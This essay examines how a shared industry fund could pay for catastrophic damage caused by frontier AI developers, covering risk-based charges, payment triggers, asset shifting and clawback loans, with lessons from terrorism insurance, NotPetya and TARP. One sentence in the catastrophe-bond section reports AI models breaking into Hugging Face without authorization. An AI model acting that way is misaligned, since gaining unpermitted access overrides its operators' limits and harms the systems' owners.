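| Responsible developers | Total shortfall | Bill for each remaining developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $300 billion | $75 billion |
| 2 | $600 billion | $200 billion |
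| 3 | $900 billion | $450 billion |

If no developer can pay more than $100 billion, two simultaneous disasters would ruin the other three developers and leave half the shortfall unpaid. With an annual cap like those of insurance guaranty funds, this fund would collect money very slowly. If the four remaining developers each had revenue of $50 billion and paid at most 2% of it a year, they would need 75 years to cover a shortfall of $300 billion, before interest. Someone else, probably the government, would need to advance the money to victims.

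A government backstop would pay faster and spare careful developers from ruin. It would also limit how much each developer could lose from a rival's mistake, giving developers less reason to monitor each other. If each of the four developers owed at most $25 billion and the government covered the rest, halving one developer's risk would be worth $125 million a year to each of its rivals instead of $375 million. That could still be enough to pay for inspections.

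### Whether compute and revenue measure risk

Friedman's risk-weighted shares could give a developer more reason both to reduce its own risk and to monitor others. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and one halves its risk. If shares were exactly proportional to risk, its share of the bill for another developer's catastrophe would fall from a quarter to a seventh, or from $75 billion to about $43 billion. Since there is roughly a 4% chance each year that one of the other four causes a catastrophe, the safer developer would save an average of about $1.3 billion a year, on top of the $0.5 billion it saves on its own potential damages.

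This incentive is surprisingly strong for a charge collected after the event, because the bill is huge and the developer will usually survive to pay it. But it depends on measuring risk accurately, and compute, parameters and revenue mostly measure size.

If shares followed only those three numbers, a developer could halve all of them and save the same $1.3 billion without making its remaining work any safer. A developer that halved its risk through better testing would save nothing on its share, and might pay more if the tests used a lot of compute. Friedman notes that a safety rule based on the number of parameters could soon become outdated, because smaller models may develop dangerous capabilities. A charge based on parameters would have the same weakness.

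Size is still likely to be somewhat related to risk, because a developer that trains more powerful models or serves more customers has more opportunities to cause harm. Trout argues that even crude prices can restrain this activity by making expansion more expensive. But a charge on revenue would fall on safe uses as well as dangerous ones, and might barely affect a company developing a dangerous model it had not yet sold.

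Cyber insurance shows how an industry can end up with crude prices. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers had little data on attacks, relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by a company's revenue or sector. Customers who improved their security often received no discount. Insurers that asked for more thorough inspections risked losing business to less demanding competitors. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have at least as much trouble, because experts do not agree on which safeguards work best.

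They also found that some insurers reduced their customers' legal liability instead of the underlying danger. After a cyberattack, lawyers hired by the insurer sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, because victims might use the findings in court. A fund whose members had $300 billion at stake would have the same incentive.

Trout accepts many of these concerns but thinks insurers can learn from them. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and commonly require certain protections. AI insurers can also test a model by trying to make it misbehave, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to failure. Trout reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor operated, which proved much more accurate than a government estimate of 1 in 20,000. This is encouraging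 evidence that insurers can price a rare danger, but a new AI model may differ from its predecessor more than one reactor differs from the next.

### What audits could add

New audit laws could give a fund better information about developers than their size alone. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But CSIS points out that the state does not license the auditors or set standards for their independence.

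A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would go further, requiring large frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor would have access to confidential material, assess whether the company's safety plan was adequate and report weaknesses in its controls.

A fund could charge more to a developer that failed to correct such weaknesses. That would reward some precautions that a formula based on compute would not. But an audit may show only that a company followed its safety plan, not that the plan reduced the chance of a catastrophe from, say, 1% to 0.5%.

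The auditors might also be too lenient. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose objection CSIS discusses, compares developers that choose and pay their own auditors to the banks that shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2007–08 financial crisis. CSIS replies that state-licensed auditors would face public supervision, and that two state schemes would forbid auditors' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but an auditor that relied on a developer for repeat business would still have a reason to please it.

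Trout's 2024 plan would instead set fees by asking experts, including the developers, to estimate the risk. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that prove more common than the experts predicted. For example, if experts expected 15% of their colleagues to choose a certain risk estimate but 30% did, those who chose it would score well. Under certain conditions, each expert does best by answering honestly if most others do. Trout suggests fining experts who collude and ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

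An advance fee based on an accurate risk estimate would correct the developer's incentive in the $400 billion example. A 1% risk of leaving $300 billion unpaid would justify a yearly fee of $3 billion, and halving the risk would cut the fee by $1.5 billion. The developer already saves $0.5 billion on its own damages, so it would receive the full $2 billion benefit. But if the experts mistakenly believed the risk was only 0.1%, the fee would be $0.3 billion, and halving that estimate would save the developer only $0.15 billion.

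## When the fund should start to pay

Accurate charges would achieve little if the fund paid too early. The trigger determines how much of a catastrophe's cost the responsible developer must bear before its rivals contribute, called the developer's retention. The trigger usually also determines how long victims wait for payment.

Friedman thinks the cleanest trigger is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay only after the responsible developer has paid all it can. He also lists three alternatives, in which rivals start paying above a fixed sum, above a set percentage of what the developer can afford, or when a designated official decides they should.

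Suppose again that a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $400 billion of damage and can pay $100 billion. Under an exhaustion threshold, halving the risk saves the developer an average of $0.5 billion a year. If rivals start paying after $40 billion, the saving falls to $0.2 billion.

The other $0.3 billion of benefit goes to the rivals. Their bill for a catastrophe rises from $300 billion to $360 billion, so halving the risk is worth $1.8 billion a year to them instead of $1.5 billion. An early trigger therefore moves part of the incentive from the developer that controls the risk to rivals that would have to persuade it to act. The developer would buy a precaution costing $0.3 billion a year under the exhaustion threshold, but under the earlier trigger it would refuse unless its rivals contributed at least $0.1 billion.

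### How the four triggers compare

| Trigger | Developer's first loss | What the developer could manipulate | How fast victims get money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustion | $100 billion | Its assets and debts | Slowly, unless the fund pays first and collects later |
| Fixed sum of $40 billion | $40 billion | The size of settlements | Once claims pass the sum |
| 40% of its capacity | $40 billion | The measure of capacity | Quickly only if the fund sets the figure in advance |
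| Official's decision | Unknown until the decision | The official's view of its importance | Within days or after years |

Insurance guaranty funds can require exhaustion and still pay within two or three months, because a court order gives them a clear starting date and the failed insurer's policies show whom it owes. After an AI catastrophe, courts might have to decide whether the developer was liable, and for how much, before anyone knew that it could not pay. A fund could shorten the wait by paying victims at once, taking over their claims and collecting from the developer until it had nothing left. The developer would still lose as much, but the fund would need a reserve or a loan.

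A fixed sum is easier to apply, but no single figure suits companies of different sizes. If the fund started at $40 billion and a start-up could pay only $5 billion, nobody would pay victims the $35 billion in between. The nuclear industry avoids this gap because every reactor owner must buy the insurance that forms the first layer. A fixed sum also gives a developer little reason to resist inflated claims once it has paid its part, since its rivals would pay the rest. The fund would therefore need the right to approve settlements.

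A percentage adjusts to the developer's size, so the start-up would pay $2 billion and the larger company $40 billion. But each would keep most of its assets after causing a disaster. A company's capacity to pay is also hard to measure after a catastrophe has wiped out much of its value.

If an official weighed all of this case by case, a developer that could not predict the decision would not know how much it stood to lose. It would also have a strong incentive to convince the official that its survival mattered.

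### Exceptions for developers that seem too important to fail

Friedman argues for exhaustion because the developer's own solvency then acts as a deductible, but he doubts that exhaustion is always best for AI. A failing developer might be close to a major safety breakthrough or best placed to prevent further harm across the industry. Its staff and technology might also pass to a less scrupulous owner, perhaps a foreign competitor. He therefore suggests that a fund could keep exhaustion as the default and allow exceptions.

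The trouble is that developers would know about the exceptions in advance. The $0.5 billion figure counts only the money that the developer could pay. Its owners would also lose its future profits if it failed. Suppose those profits are worth another $100 billion, and that a rescued developer would keep them and pay only $40 billion:

| What the owners expect | Average loss from a catastrophe | Yearly value to them of halving the risk |
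| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain failure | $200 billion | $1.0 billion |
| An even chance of rescue | $120 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Certain rescue | $40 billion | $0.2 billion |

Owners who expect a rescue can become less cautious even if the rescue never happens. The table probably overstates the difference, since customers and regulators might abandon a developer that had caused a catastrophe even if its rivals kept it solvent.

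An exception for important safety work could also discourage developers from sharing their safety tools, which Friedman hopes they will do. A company that published its best methods would be easier to replace, and so less likely to qualify for a rescue.

Governments can often save a company's work without saving its owners. Britain, for example, kept the energy supplier Bulb running after it failed. An administrator could similarly keep a failed developer's safety researchers at work, secure its models and refuse to sell them to a dangerous buyer, while the shareholders lost everything. But researchers whose shares had become worthless might leave, and running a frontier developer is expensive. These are reasons to plan and pay for an orderly takeover, but they do not require rivals to cover $60 billion for the owners.

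### How a developer could reduce its ability to pay

An exhaustion threshold gives a developer's owners a reason to keep little money in the company. For every $1 billion they put out of reach before a catastrophe, their rivals would have to pay $1 billion more. Under a threshold of 40% of capacity, putting $1 billion out of reach would save the developer $0.4 billion. Under a fixed threshold of $40 billion, it would save nothing, as long as the developer still had $40 billion left.

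The table shows three ways to reduce the $100 billion in the example. The last column divides the unpaid damages equally among the four rivals.

| What the developer does | Left for victims | Yearly value to owners of halving the risk | Bill for each rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $100 billion | $0.50 billion | $75 billion |
| Pays a dividend of $30 billion | $70 billion | $0.35 billion | $82.5 billion |
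| Borrows $50 billion against its data centres and pays it to shareholders | $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $87.5 billion |
| Runs its models through a subsidiary with $10 billion | $10 billion | $0.05 billion | $97.5 billion |

Secured debt matters because the lender can take the data centres before victims get anything. Borrowing doesn't hurt victims if the cash stays in the company, but here it has gone to the shareholders. The subsidiary protects its parent only if courts treat the two as separate, which they usually do. Some British energy companies benefited from a similar separation when the parent kept valuable contracts and let its supply business fail.

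US fraudulent-transfer law offers some protection by letting creditors reverse payments that a company made to cheat them, or made while insolvent for too little in return. But a solvent developer that pays a large dividend two years before an unexpected accident has probably done neither. Companies also have ordinary reasons to pay dividends, borrow against equipment and set up subsidiaries, so creditors would struggle to prove a bad motive.

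A fund would therefore need rules that apply before harm occurs. It could treat a corporate group as one member, so that the parent must pay before rivals do. It could forbid dividends that would reduce a developer's available assets below a required level. Legislators could also rank catastrophe victims ahead of secured lenders. Lenders would then have a reason to examine a developer's safety, although they would charge more to finance data centres.

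Compulsory insurance would provide money that owners could not withdraw. Friedman notes that it would also raise the point at which rivals start to pay. If the developer in the example bought $20 billion of cover, that point would rise from $100 billion to $120 billion. Double liability, which Goodspeed linked to fewer bank failures, would go further by letting the fund collect from shareholders who had already taken money out. Collecting from a few large investors would be simpler than collecting from millions of small ones.

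### How the US terrorism programme decides when to pay

The United States already has a government backstop with a detailed trigger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, insurers began to exclude terrorism from business policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer this cover, and in return the government promises to share very large losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), published by the Treasury, explains the steps:

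1. The Treasury Secretary certifies that an act of terrorism has taken place, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attackers must have meant to coerce the public or the government, and the insurance losses must be at least $5 million.
2. The whole industry's insured losses from certified acts that year must pass $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance that the programme covers.
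4. Above that deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%. Neither pays for total losses above $100 billion in a year.

If an insurer with $1 billion of these premiums loses $700 million in a certified attack, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million.

The Treasury must later recover 140% of what it spent, unless insurers' own payments reach a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026). If the $400 million were its only payment, it would collect $560 million through a surcharge on business insurance. The programme covers roughly $327 billion of premiums, so the surcharge would add about $17 to a $10,000 premium. Businesses pay it even if they bought no terrorism cover and their insurer received no federal money. Recoupment therefore protects taxpayers,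 but it does not make an insurer that needed help pay more than any other.

Payment under the programme depends on an official's decision, a fixed sum and a share of each insurer's capacity. The programme calculates the deductible for a whole corporate group, so an insurer cannot lower it by moving risky policies into a small affiliate.

However, premiums can be a poor measure of capacity. In the Treasury's model of an attack on Newark, New Jersey, large commercial insurers would lose $560 million and receive nothing, because all their losses would fall within their deductibles. Captives would lose $408 million, but the government would pay $276 million of it, because captives' premiums are small compared with the property at risk and their deductibles are therefore small too. An AI fund that measured capacity by revenue would similarly set too low a deductible for a developer with a dangerous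 model, rich investors and few customers.

### Whether the terrorism programme encourages risk

The government has never certified an attack under the programme (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). So nobody has seen how insurers behave after a payment, or how fast an official would act. The evidence of moral hazard that Trout and colleagues cite can come only from what people did while they expected help.

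Insurers do not cause terrorist attacks, so the programme could affect risk only indirectly. Property owners might spend less on security, and insurers might cover too many buildings in one district. The Federal Insurance Office's main conclusions are about whether businesses can buy terrorism cover at a reasonable price. The office finds that they generally can, but none of these conclusions deals with security spending or the concentration of cover.

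An older concern was that cheap government cover would displace private insurance. In 2005 the Treasury advised against renewing the programme in its existing form because it was likely to hold back "innovation and capacity building", Insurance Journal reported. Congress renewed it but made it less generous, introducing an industry threshold of $50 million in 2006 and raising it in stages to $200 million by 2020. Private reinsurance for terrorism has grown significantly since the programme began. That fits the Treasury's argument, although reinsurers also had time to recover from 2001 and build better models. The Treasury now supports the programme and believes private insurers still could not absorb the risk alone.

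The programme will expire on December 31, 2027 unless Congress extends it. The House and Senate have each passed an extension to 2034, but their bills differ. The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). House leaders scheduled another vote on terrorism insurance for the second week of December 2026, Newsroom America reported.

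The programme would not cover an AI accident even if Congress extended it, because certification depends on the attackers' intent. The Treasury modelled a terrorist attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, that would cause about $14.6 billion of insured losses, nearly 90% of them from disrupted computer systems. The government would pay $4.8 billion. If a faulty AI model shut down the same data centres, the losses could be as large, but the government would pay nothing. Most cyberattacks on US companies probably would not qualify either, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank.

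### The cost of vague wording

If a policy does not say clearly which events it covers, the insurer and the policyholder can end up in a dispute, as happened after the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017. The malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the attack, and several insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

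Merck sued in 2018. A New Jersey court ruled in its favour more than three years later, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a company far from any battlefield. About $700 million was still in dispute. The two sides settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court heard the case. In 2022, the food company Mondelez settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, over a claim of about $100 million.

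Many victims of a catastrophe could not survive the six and a half years that Merck waited for the last of its money. The settlements also left future victims with little guidance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies says there is still no settled case law on what counts as "cyber war" in an insurance policy.

The terrorism programme avoids delays from this kind of lawsuit by making the Treasury Secretary's certification final, with no review by the courts. But the Secretary can still delay payments by hesitating to certify. An AI fund could set a deadline for the official's decision and let payments begin automatically if the official misses it.

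### Triggers tied to a measured event

Some catastrophe bonds avoid arguments about fault and intention by paying when an instrument records a specified event, such as a hurricane above a certain strength. Investors can check the reading within days, but it may not match the damage.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had this problem. They paid only if an outbreak met fixed conditions for its size, growth and spread. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until the spring of 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

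AI Frontiers compares three triggers for AI catastrophe bonds. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the event might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. Paying when AI-related losses across the industry pass a set level would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but a careless developer would then bear less of the cost of its own failures.

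A measured trigger is harder to design for AI than for hurricanes. A trigger based on unauthorized access might have released money when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although that was no catastrophe. The same trigger could miss a model that helped someone design a biological weapon without breaking into anything. Weather agencies also measure hurricanes independently, while an AI developer may control the only records of what its model did. If reporting an incident could cost the developer money, it would have a reason not to look for one.

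AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when a measured event occurs and releasing it when a court finds liability. This would protect the money during the court case, but victims would still have to wait. A fund could release a small part immediately for urgent needs and hold the rest.

Bonds could supply only a small part of the payout. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350–500 million of cover at first, roughly 0.1% of the damage in the $400 billion example. That could pay for emergency help, but the fund would still need another trigger for paying the rest.

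### Disputed causes

Suppose attackers use AI to bring down a power grid, and investigators can tell that it was a frontier model but not which developer made it. An exhaustion threshold cannot work in this case because nobody knows which developer must pay first.

The fund could divide the damages equally among developers until the evidence improved. In the example, each of the five developers would pay $80 billion. If investigators identified the responsible developer, it would owe $100 billion and the others $75 billion each. The total would not change, so the fund could correct the shares without taking money back from victims. In 1980, California's highest court used a related idea for women harmed before birth by the drug DES. The women could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share.

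Equal shares would preserve most of the incentive to reduce risk, even if investigators could never identify the responsible developer. A developer that halved its own risk would then save 0.5% of $80 billion, or $0.4 billion a year, compared with $0.5 billion if investigators could always identify who was responsible. But each developer would need to have $80 billion available, and a smaller one might not.

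It may be harder to decide whether AI caused the damage, because the attackers might have succeeded without it. A fund could ask an independent panel to decide, by a fixed date, whether AI probably made a substantial difference. Developers would end up paying for ordinary crime if the panel's standard were too low, but too strict a standard would leave victims in Merck's position.

### Many small losses with one cause

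A catastrophe might consist of many modest losses. CSIS warns that the failure of one widely used model could cause thousands of linked losses at otherwise unrelated businesses. If 100,000 companies each lost $2 million, the total would be $200 billion, but no single court judgment would come close to a $40 billion trigger.

The fund would therefore have to add claims together. The terrorism programme does this by counting all certified losses in a calendar year. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants a separate federal programme for cyber insurance that would also start paying when combined losses reached a set level, since one flaw in common software can affect an insurer's customers all at once.

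The fund could add up only losses that came from the same flaw in the same model within, say, twelve months. If it added up every loss from AI, rivals would pay for a developer's routine product faults. Developers would argue about whether two failures came from the same flaw, so the fund would need access to technical records.

Exhaustion makes this simpler in one respect, because a developer's debts add up whatever caused them. But the fund would have to separate catastrophe claims from other debts, or rivals might have to pay for a developer that went bankrupt over copyright lawsuits.

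### Stolen and openly released models

If a thief uses a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, the developer may argue that the thief alone is to blame. Friedman's fund covers only damages that a developer owes, so victims would get nothing if a court agreed. Legislators could instead make the developer pay first for harm done with any model stolen from it. The developer would then have a strong reason to improve its security, and rivals would have a reason to check it. The rule should apply whoever the thief is. If it excluded theft by foreign governments, victims could face the same argument over attribution as in the NotPetya case.

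Openly released models raise a different problem, because anyone can copy and alter them and the developer cannot take them back. Someone who removes the safeguards and sells the altered version should pay first, but will rarely have much money. The original developer may not have much either, since it gives the model away. If it could pay only $1 billion of the $400 billion, four rivals would owe almost $100 billion each for a model they could not withdraw.

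The harm might also occur years after the release, when the developer had closed or spent its money. An exhaustion threshold would then leave nearly the whole bill to the surviving companies. The best time to make the developer provide for the damage is before the release, while it can still choose whether to release the model. A fund could require insurance or a deposit at that point, priced according to what the model can do. The requirement would discourage some harmless releases by small developers, so it should apply only to models capable of catastrophic harm.

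## Making the rescued firm repay

If a fund pays before the responsible developer has run out of money, it can try to recover the money from the developer later. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as conditional loans that the developer would repay to the fund over time. Such a clawback loan would let the developer stay in business without keeping its rivals' money.

In the running example, a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $400 billion of damage and can pay $100 billion. Suppose that after such damage the developer pays the first $40 billion, the fund lends it the next $60 billion, and its rivals pay the other $300 billion outright. If the developer is equally likely to repay all of the loan or none of it, it expects to bear $70 billion of the damage.

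| Arrangement | Developer expects to bear | Yearly value to developer of halving the risk | Yearly value to rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals pay above $40 billion, no repayment | $40 billion | $0.20 billion | $1.80 billion |
| Loan with a 50% chance of repayment | $70 billion | $0.35 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Loan with certain repayment | $100 billion | $0.50 billion | $1.50 billion |
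| Exhaustion | $100 billion | $0.50 billion | $1.50 billion |

Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of repayment makes halving the risk worth another $30 million a year to the developer. The loan therefore deters risk-taking only if the developer expects to survive, earn enough to repay, and face a fund that insists on payment.

The last two rows are equal only if one ignores the future profits that owners lose when the developer fails. If those profits are again worth $100 billion, halving the risk is worth $1 billion a year to owners who expect failure, but only $500 million a year to owners who expect a loan and full repayment.

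Once a firm has exhausted its own resources, there may be nobody left to repay the fund. If the business could still earn large profits, the fund could take it over and sell it, leaving the old owners with nothing. Clawback loans therefore matter mainly when the fund pays before the firm's own resources run out.

Friedman also suggests restricting the developer's access to government grants and regulatory safe harbours, which protect firms from penalties if they meet certain conditions. This would hurt the developer even if the fund later forgave the loan. But it would also reduce the developer's income, making it less likely to repay.

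### Terms that decide how much comes back

The US government set such terms when it rescued banks in 2008. Through the Capital Purchase Program, the largest part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the Treasury invested $204.9 billion in 707 financial firms. In return, it received preferred shares that paid 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, along with warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at a set price (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012, *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*). Preferred shares rank behind a company's debts but ahead of its ordinary shares. The programme also restricted executive pay, dividends and share buybacks.

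At those rates, a developer would pay $3 billion a year in interest on a $60 billion loan at first and $5.4 billion later, so it would have a reason to repay early. An interest-free loan would be partly a gift, because ten yearly payments of $6 billion are worth only about $37 billion today to a company that can earn 10% on its money. Even a developer certain to repay would then bear about $77 billion instead of $100 billion.

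The fund's rank among creditors matters if the developer fails later. Suppose the developer then has $50 billion in assets and still owes $60 billion to the fund and $30 billion to other lenders. The fund gets back $50 billion if it ranks first, about $33 billion if all rank equally, and $20 billion if it ranks last. Ranking first protects the rivals, but other lenders may then refuse the developer the money it needs to recover.

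Collateral would also protect the fund, but by the time of a catastrophe the developer may have pledged its data centres to someone else. The fund would therefore have to obtain any claim on them when the developer joined.

Warrants let the fund share in a recovery. On the Treasury's terms, they would cover shares worth 15% of the loan, or $9 billion, and the fund would gain that much if the share price doubled. The government also took stock and warrants from Citigroup in 2008 for guaranteeing part of $306 billion of its assets, and never had to pay out on the guarantee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). If rivals held the warrants, they would profit from the rescued developer's success and might compete with it less, so an independent trustee or the government could hold the warrants instead.

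Limits on dividends and buybacks keep money in the company until it has repaid the fund. Limits on pay are riskier, because a developer rescued for its safety research could lose the researchers. To avoid this, the fund could restrict only senior managers' pay. It could also require regular audits, a minimum safety budget, or an inspector's approval before the developer releases a more powerful model.

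Finally, somebody must have the power to forgive the debt, and the developer will lobby them. Rivals might agree to forgive it to avoid another expensive failure, and a government might press them to do so on national security grounds. The fund could instead exchange any unpaid debt for shares, so that the old owners give up part of the company whenever the fund gives up part of its claim. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, suggest designing bank aid in advance so that its terms are less political. An AI fund has the same reason to decide who can forgive debt, and on what terms, before anyone needs a loan.

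### How debt can encourage another gamble

A large loan can encourage the risk-taking it was meant to discourage. Suppose the rescued developer's business is worth $70 billion and it owes the fund $60 billion, which leaves its owners with $10 billion. It could rush out a new model that is equally likely to raise the value of the business to $100 billion or cut it to $30 billion. On average, this would reduce the value by $5 billion. But the owners would have an even chance of $40 billion or nothing, so their expected stake would double to $20 billion, while the fund's expected repayment would fall from $60 billion to $45 billion. Limited liability gives the owners of a weak insurer the same incentive.

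Warrants would reduce the temptation, but to remove the owners' expected gain in this example, they would have to give the fund two-thirds of any rise in the value of the owners' stake above $10 billion. The figures also exclude the harm that a rushed model might do to other people. If it caused a second catastrophe, the developer would have even less money to compensate the victims.

Debt can also discourage spending on safety. Suppose the developer has no spare cash, so its owners would have to put in $1 billion of new money for a precaution that would add $1.5 billion to the company's value. If there is a 50% chance that the company will default and its creditors will take everything, the owners can expect only $0.75 billion back. They will refuse to fund the precaution, even though it is worth more than it costs.

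The fund could lend less, or take shares from the start instead of a fixed debt. It could also collect a percentage of profits, so that a bad year would not push the developer into default. Repayment would then take longer, and the developer would have a reason to understate its profits. Whatever form repayment took, the fund could let the developer cover an agreed safety budget before repaying anything.

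### What banks did after receiving repayable aid

Studies of TARP show how firms behaved after a rescue with many of these terms. Duchin and Sosyura read the public filings of 521 listed banks and other financial firms to find out which had applied for TARP funds. Of the 416 applicants, the authorities approved 329. Duchin and Sosyura compared how approved and unapproved applicants changed after the programme began. They used nearly all US mortgage applications from 2006 to 2010 to separate banks' decisions from changes in who sought mortgages.

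Approved banks did not lend significantly more than the others, but they lent to riskier borrowers. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with unapproved banks. They also moved towards riskier corporate loans and securities. Relative to unapproved banks, their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6%, yet their estimated default risk rose by 21.4%.

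Capital ratios did not reflect this because the rules gave all mortgages the same weight. A bank that replaced a safe $200,000 mortgage with a risky one of the same size reported the same ratio. An AI fund that based its conditions on a few simple measures, such as computing power, could miss a similar increase in risk.

Fifty-one approved firms turned the money down, and their mortgage lending became riskier by about as much as that of the banks that took it. So neither the money nor its conditions seem to have been the main cause. Duchin and Sosyura think approval led banks to believe that the government would probably protect them again. Among banks that repaid in 2009, the shift towards risky mortgages was about a third smaller than in the main sample, though the estimate was less precise. The shift was almost twice as large at banks with little capital as at banks with more. The journal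 version, *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014), also concludes that aided banks looked safer by regulatory ratios while becoming more likely to default.

Berger, Roman and Sedunov (2017), in *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?*, reached a more favourable result by measuring how much each bank endangered the financial system. One measure was the extra capital a bank would need in a crisis, relative to its market value. Aided banks improved on this measure by 63 percentage points, or 78% of the sample average, compared with applicants that the authorities did not approve. They improved on a second measure by 35 points.

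More than 99% of the improvement in the second measure came from lower leverage, meaning less debt relative to the market value of the bank's shares. This partly reconciles the two studies, because a bank can make riskier loans and still have more capital to absorb losses. The studies still differ on the net effect, since Duchin and Sosyura found that the riskier loans and securities more than offset the extra capital. The period studied may also matter, because Berger and colleagues followed banks until the end of 2012 and found that the benefit was fairly short-lived and might have reversed.

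### Whether the aided banks were different to begin with

The authorities favoured healthy banks, so the banks they turned down may have been about to get worse anyway, which would make the aid look more protective than it was. This is a serious problem for Berger and colleagues' study, because only about 13% of the banks in their sample went without aid. Duchin and Sosyura worry about the opposite bias, that the Treasury may have approved banks whose risk was about to rise. That seems less likely if the Treasury favoured healthy banks, so their finding is harder to dismiss.

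Both studies matched aided banks with similar unaided ones. They also used political connections to estimate the effect of aid, since a bank was more likely to win approval if its local member of Congress sat on a relevant House finance committee. This method works only if connections did not affect a bank's risk in any other way. But well-connected banks may have expected help with or without the programme, which could itself have changed how much risk they took.

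Berger and colleagues also repeated their analysis as if the aid had begun in 2004. They found no similar improvement at the banks that would later receive it, so the result does not simply continue an earlier trend. This check cannot rule out differences between those banks and the others that appeared only in the crisis.

Other research is also divided, though more of it suggests that bailouts increase risk. Ncube (2018) found that TARP did not reduce banks' risk of extreme losses, and that share prices fell more at banks that received more aid. Esade's *Risky business* reports that Del Viva and colleagues, who studied 1980 to 2014, found that bailouts encouraged banks to take lottery-like risks.

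In Germany, Berger and co-authors found that banks took less risk after receiving capital support. Duchin and Sosyura point out that the German support was compulsory, went to the weakest 7% of banks and came with close supervision, whereas American banks applied for aid and approval was a sign of official confidence. An AI fund would do better to follow the German model and attach strict supervision to its loans. But Berger and co-authors also found that the support worked mainly outside financial crises, and an AI catastrophe might well cause one.

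Aid can also change competition. Berger and Roman (2013) found that TARP gave aided banks an advantage over their competitors, probably because customers thought the aided banks were safer, although the cost of the aid offset part of the advantage. The gains came mainly or entirely from banks that repaid early. A rescued AI developer is less likely to gain customers this way, since it would have just caused a catastrophe. But if everyone knew that its rivals would keep it in business, lenders and business customers might still prefer it to a smaller developer that the fund would let fail.

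None of these studies tests whether the prospect of repayment makes a firm more careful before it causes harm. TARP helped hundreds of banks through a general crisis, and it did not pay damages they owed to victims. The studies are better evidence about how firms behave once they know someone will rescue them.

### Recovering money from managers and owners

A fund can also pursue the people who ran or owned the company. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, take over and wind down a financial company whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. According to Hinshaw's *FDIC Rules Designed to Claw Back Executive Compensation in Receivership Situations*, the Act requires the FDIC to make managers, directors and others bear losses in line with their responsibility for the company's condition.

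The eCFR's *Recoupment of compensation from senior executives and directors* lets the FDIC sue senior executives and directors for up to two years' pay, or more if they committed fraud. The FDIC must show that they were less careful than an ordinarily prudent person and that this contributed materially to the failure. The rule presumes that the chair, chief executive, president and chief financial officer were responsible, so they have to prove that they took proper care. The presumption does not cover people who joined in the last two years to help save the company. An AI fund would need a similar exception, because competent people might otherwise refuse to run a rescued developer.

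The pay rule remains untested. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) explains that regulators did not use this part of the Act, which excludes insured banks, when three large banks failed in 2023. Two of the three had no parent company, and the parent of the third, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), went through ordinary bankruptcy. GAO also reports that the FDIC still had to develop rules on risk-based assessments and on banning executives from certain activities, fifteen years after Congress required them.

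In March 2026, a bipartisan group of 14 senators reintroduced a bill that would apply to ordinary bank failures. It would require the FDIC to seek all or part of three years' executive pay after any bank with at least $10 billion in assets fails, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators reintroduce bill to ‘claw back’ bank executive pay* (2026). Orrick's *Senators reintroduce bipartisan bill to hold executives of failed banks financially accountable* (2026) adds that the bill would cover controlling stockholders and profits from trading securities. A similar bill failed after SVB's collapse.

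The FDIC has nevertheless recovered money from SVB's parent. In 2023 the FDIC guaranteed the deposits above the insurance limit at SVB and Signature Bank, and charged the estimated $16.7 billion cost to 110 other banks. State regulators had closed both banks, so their shareholders and leaders were not rescued. SVB's parent then demanded $1.71 billion it had deposited at SVB. The FDIC refused, arguing that executives had "gambled" with depositors' money. The parent replied that regulators were using hindsight to criticize reasonable decisions (Sanneh 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*).

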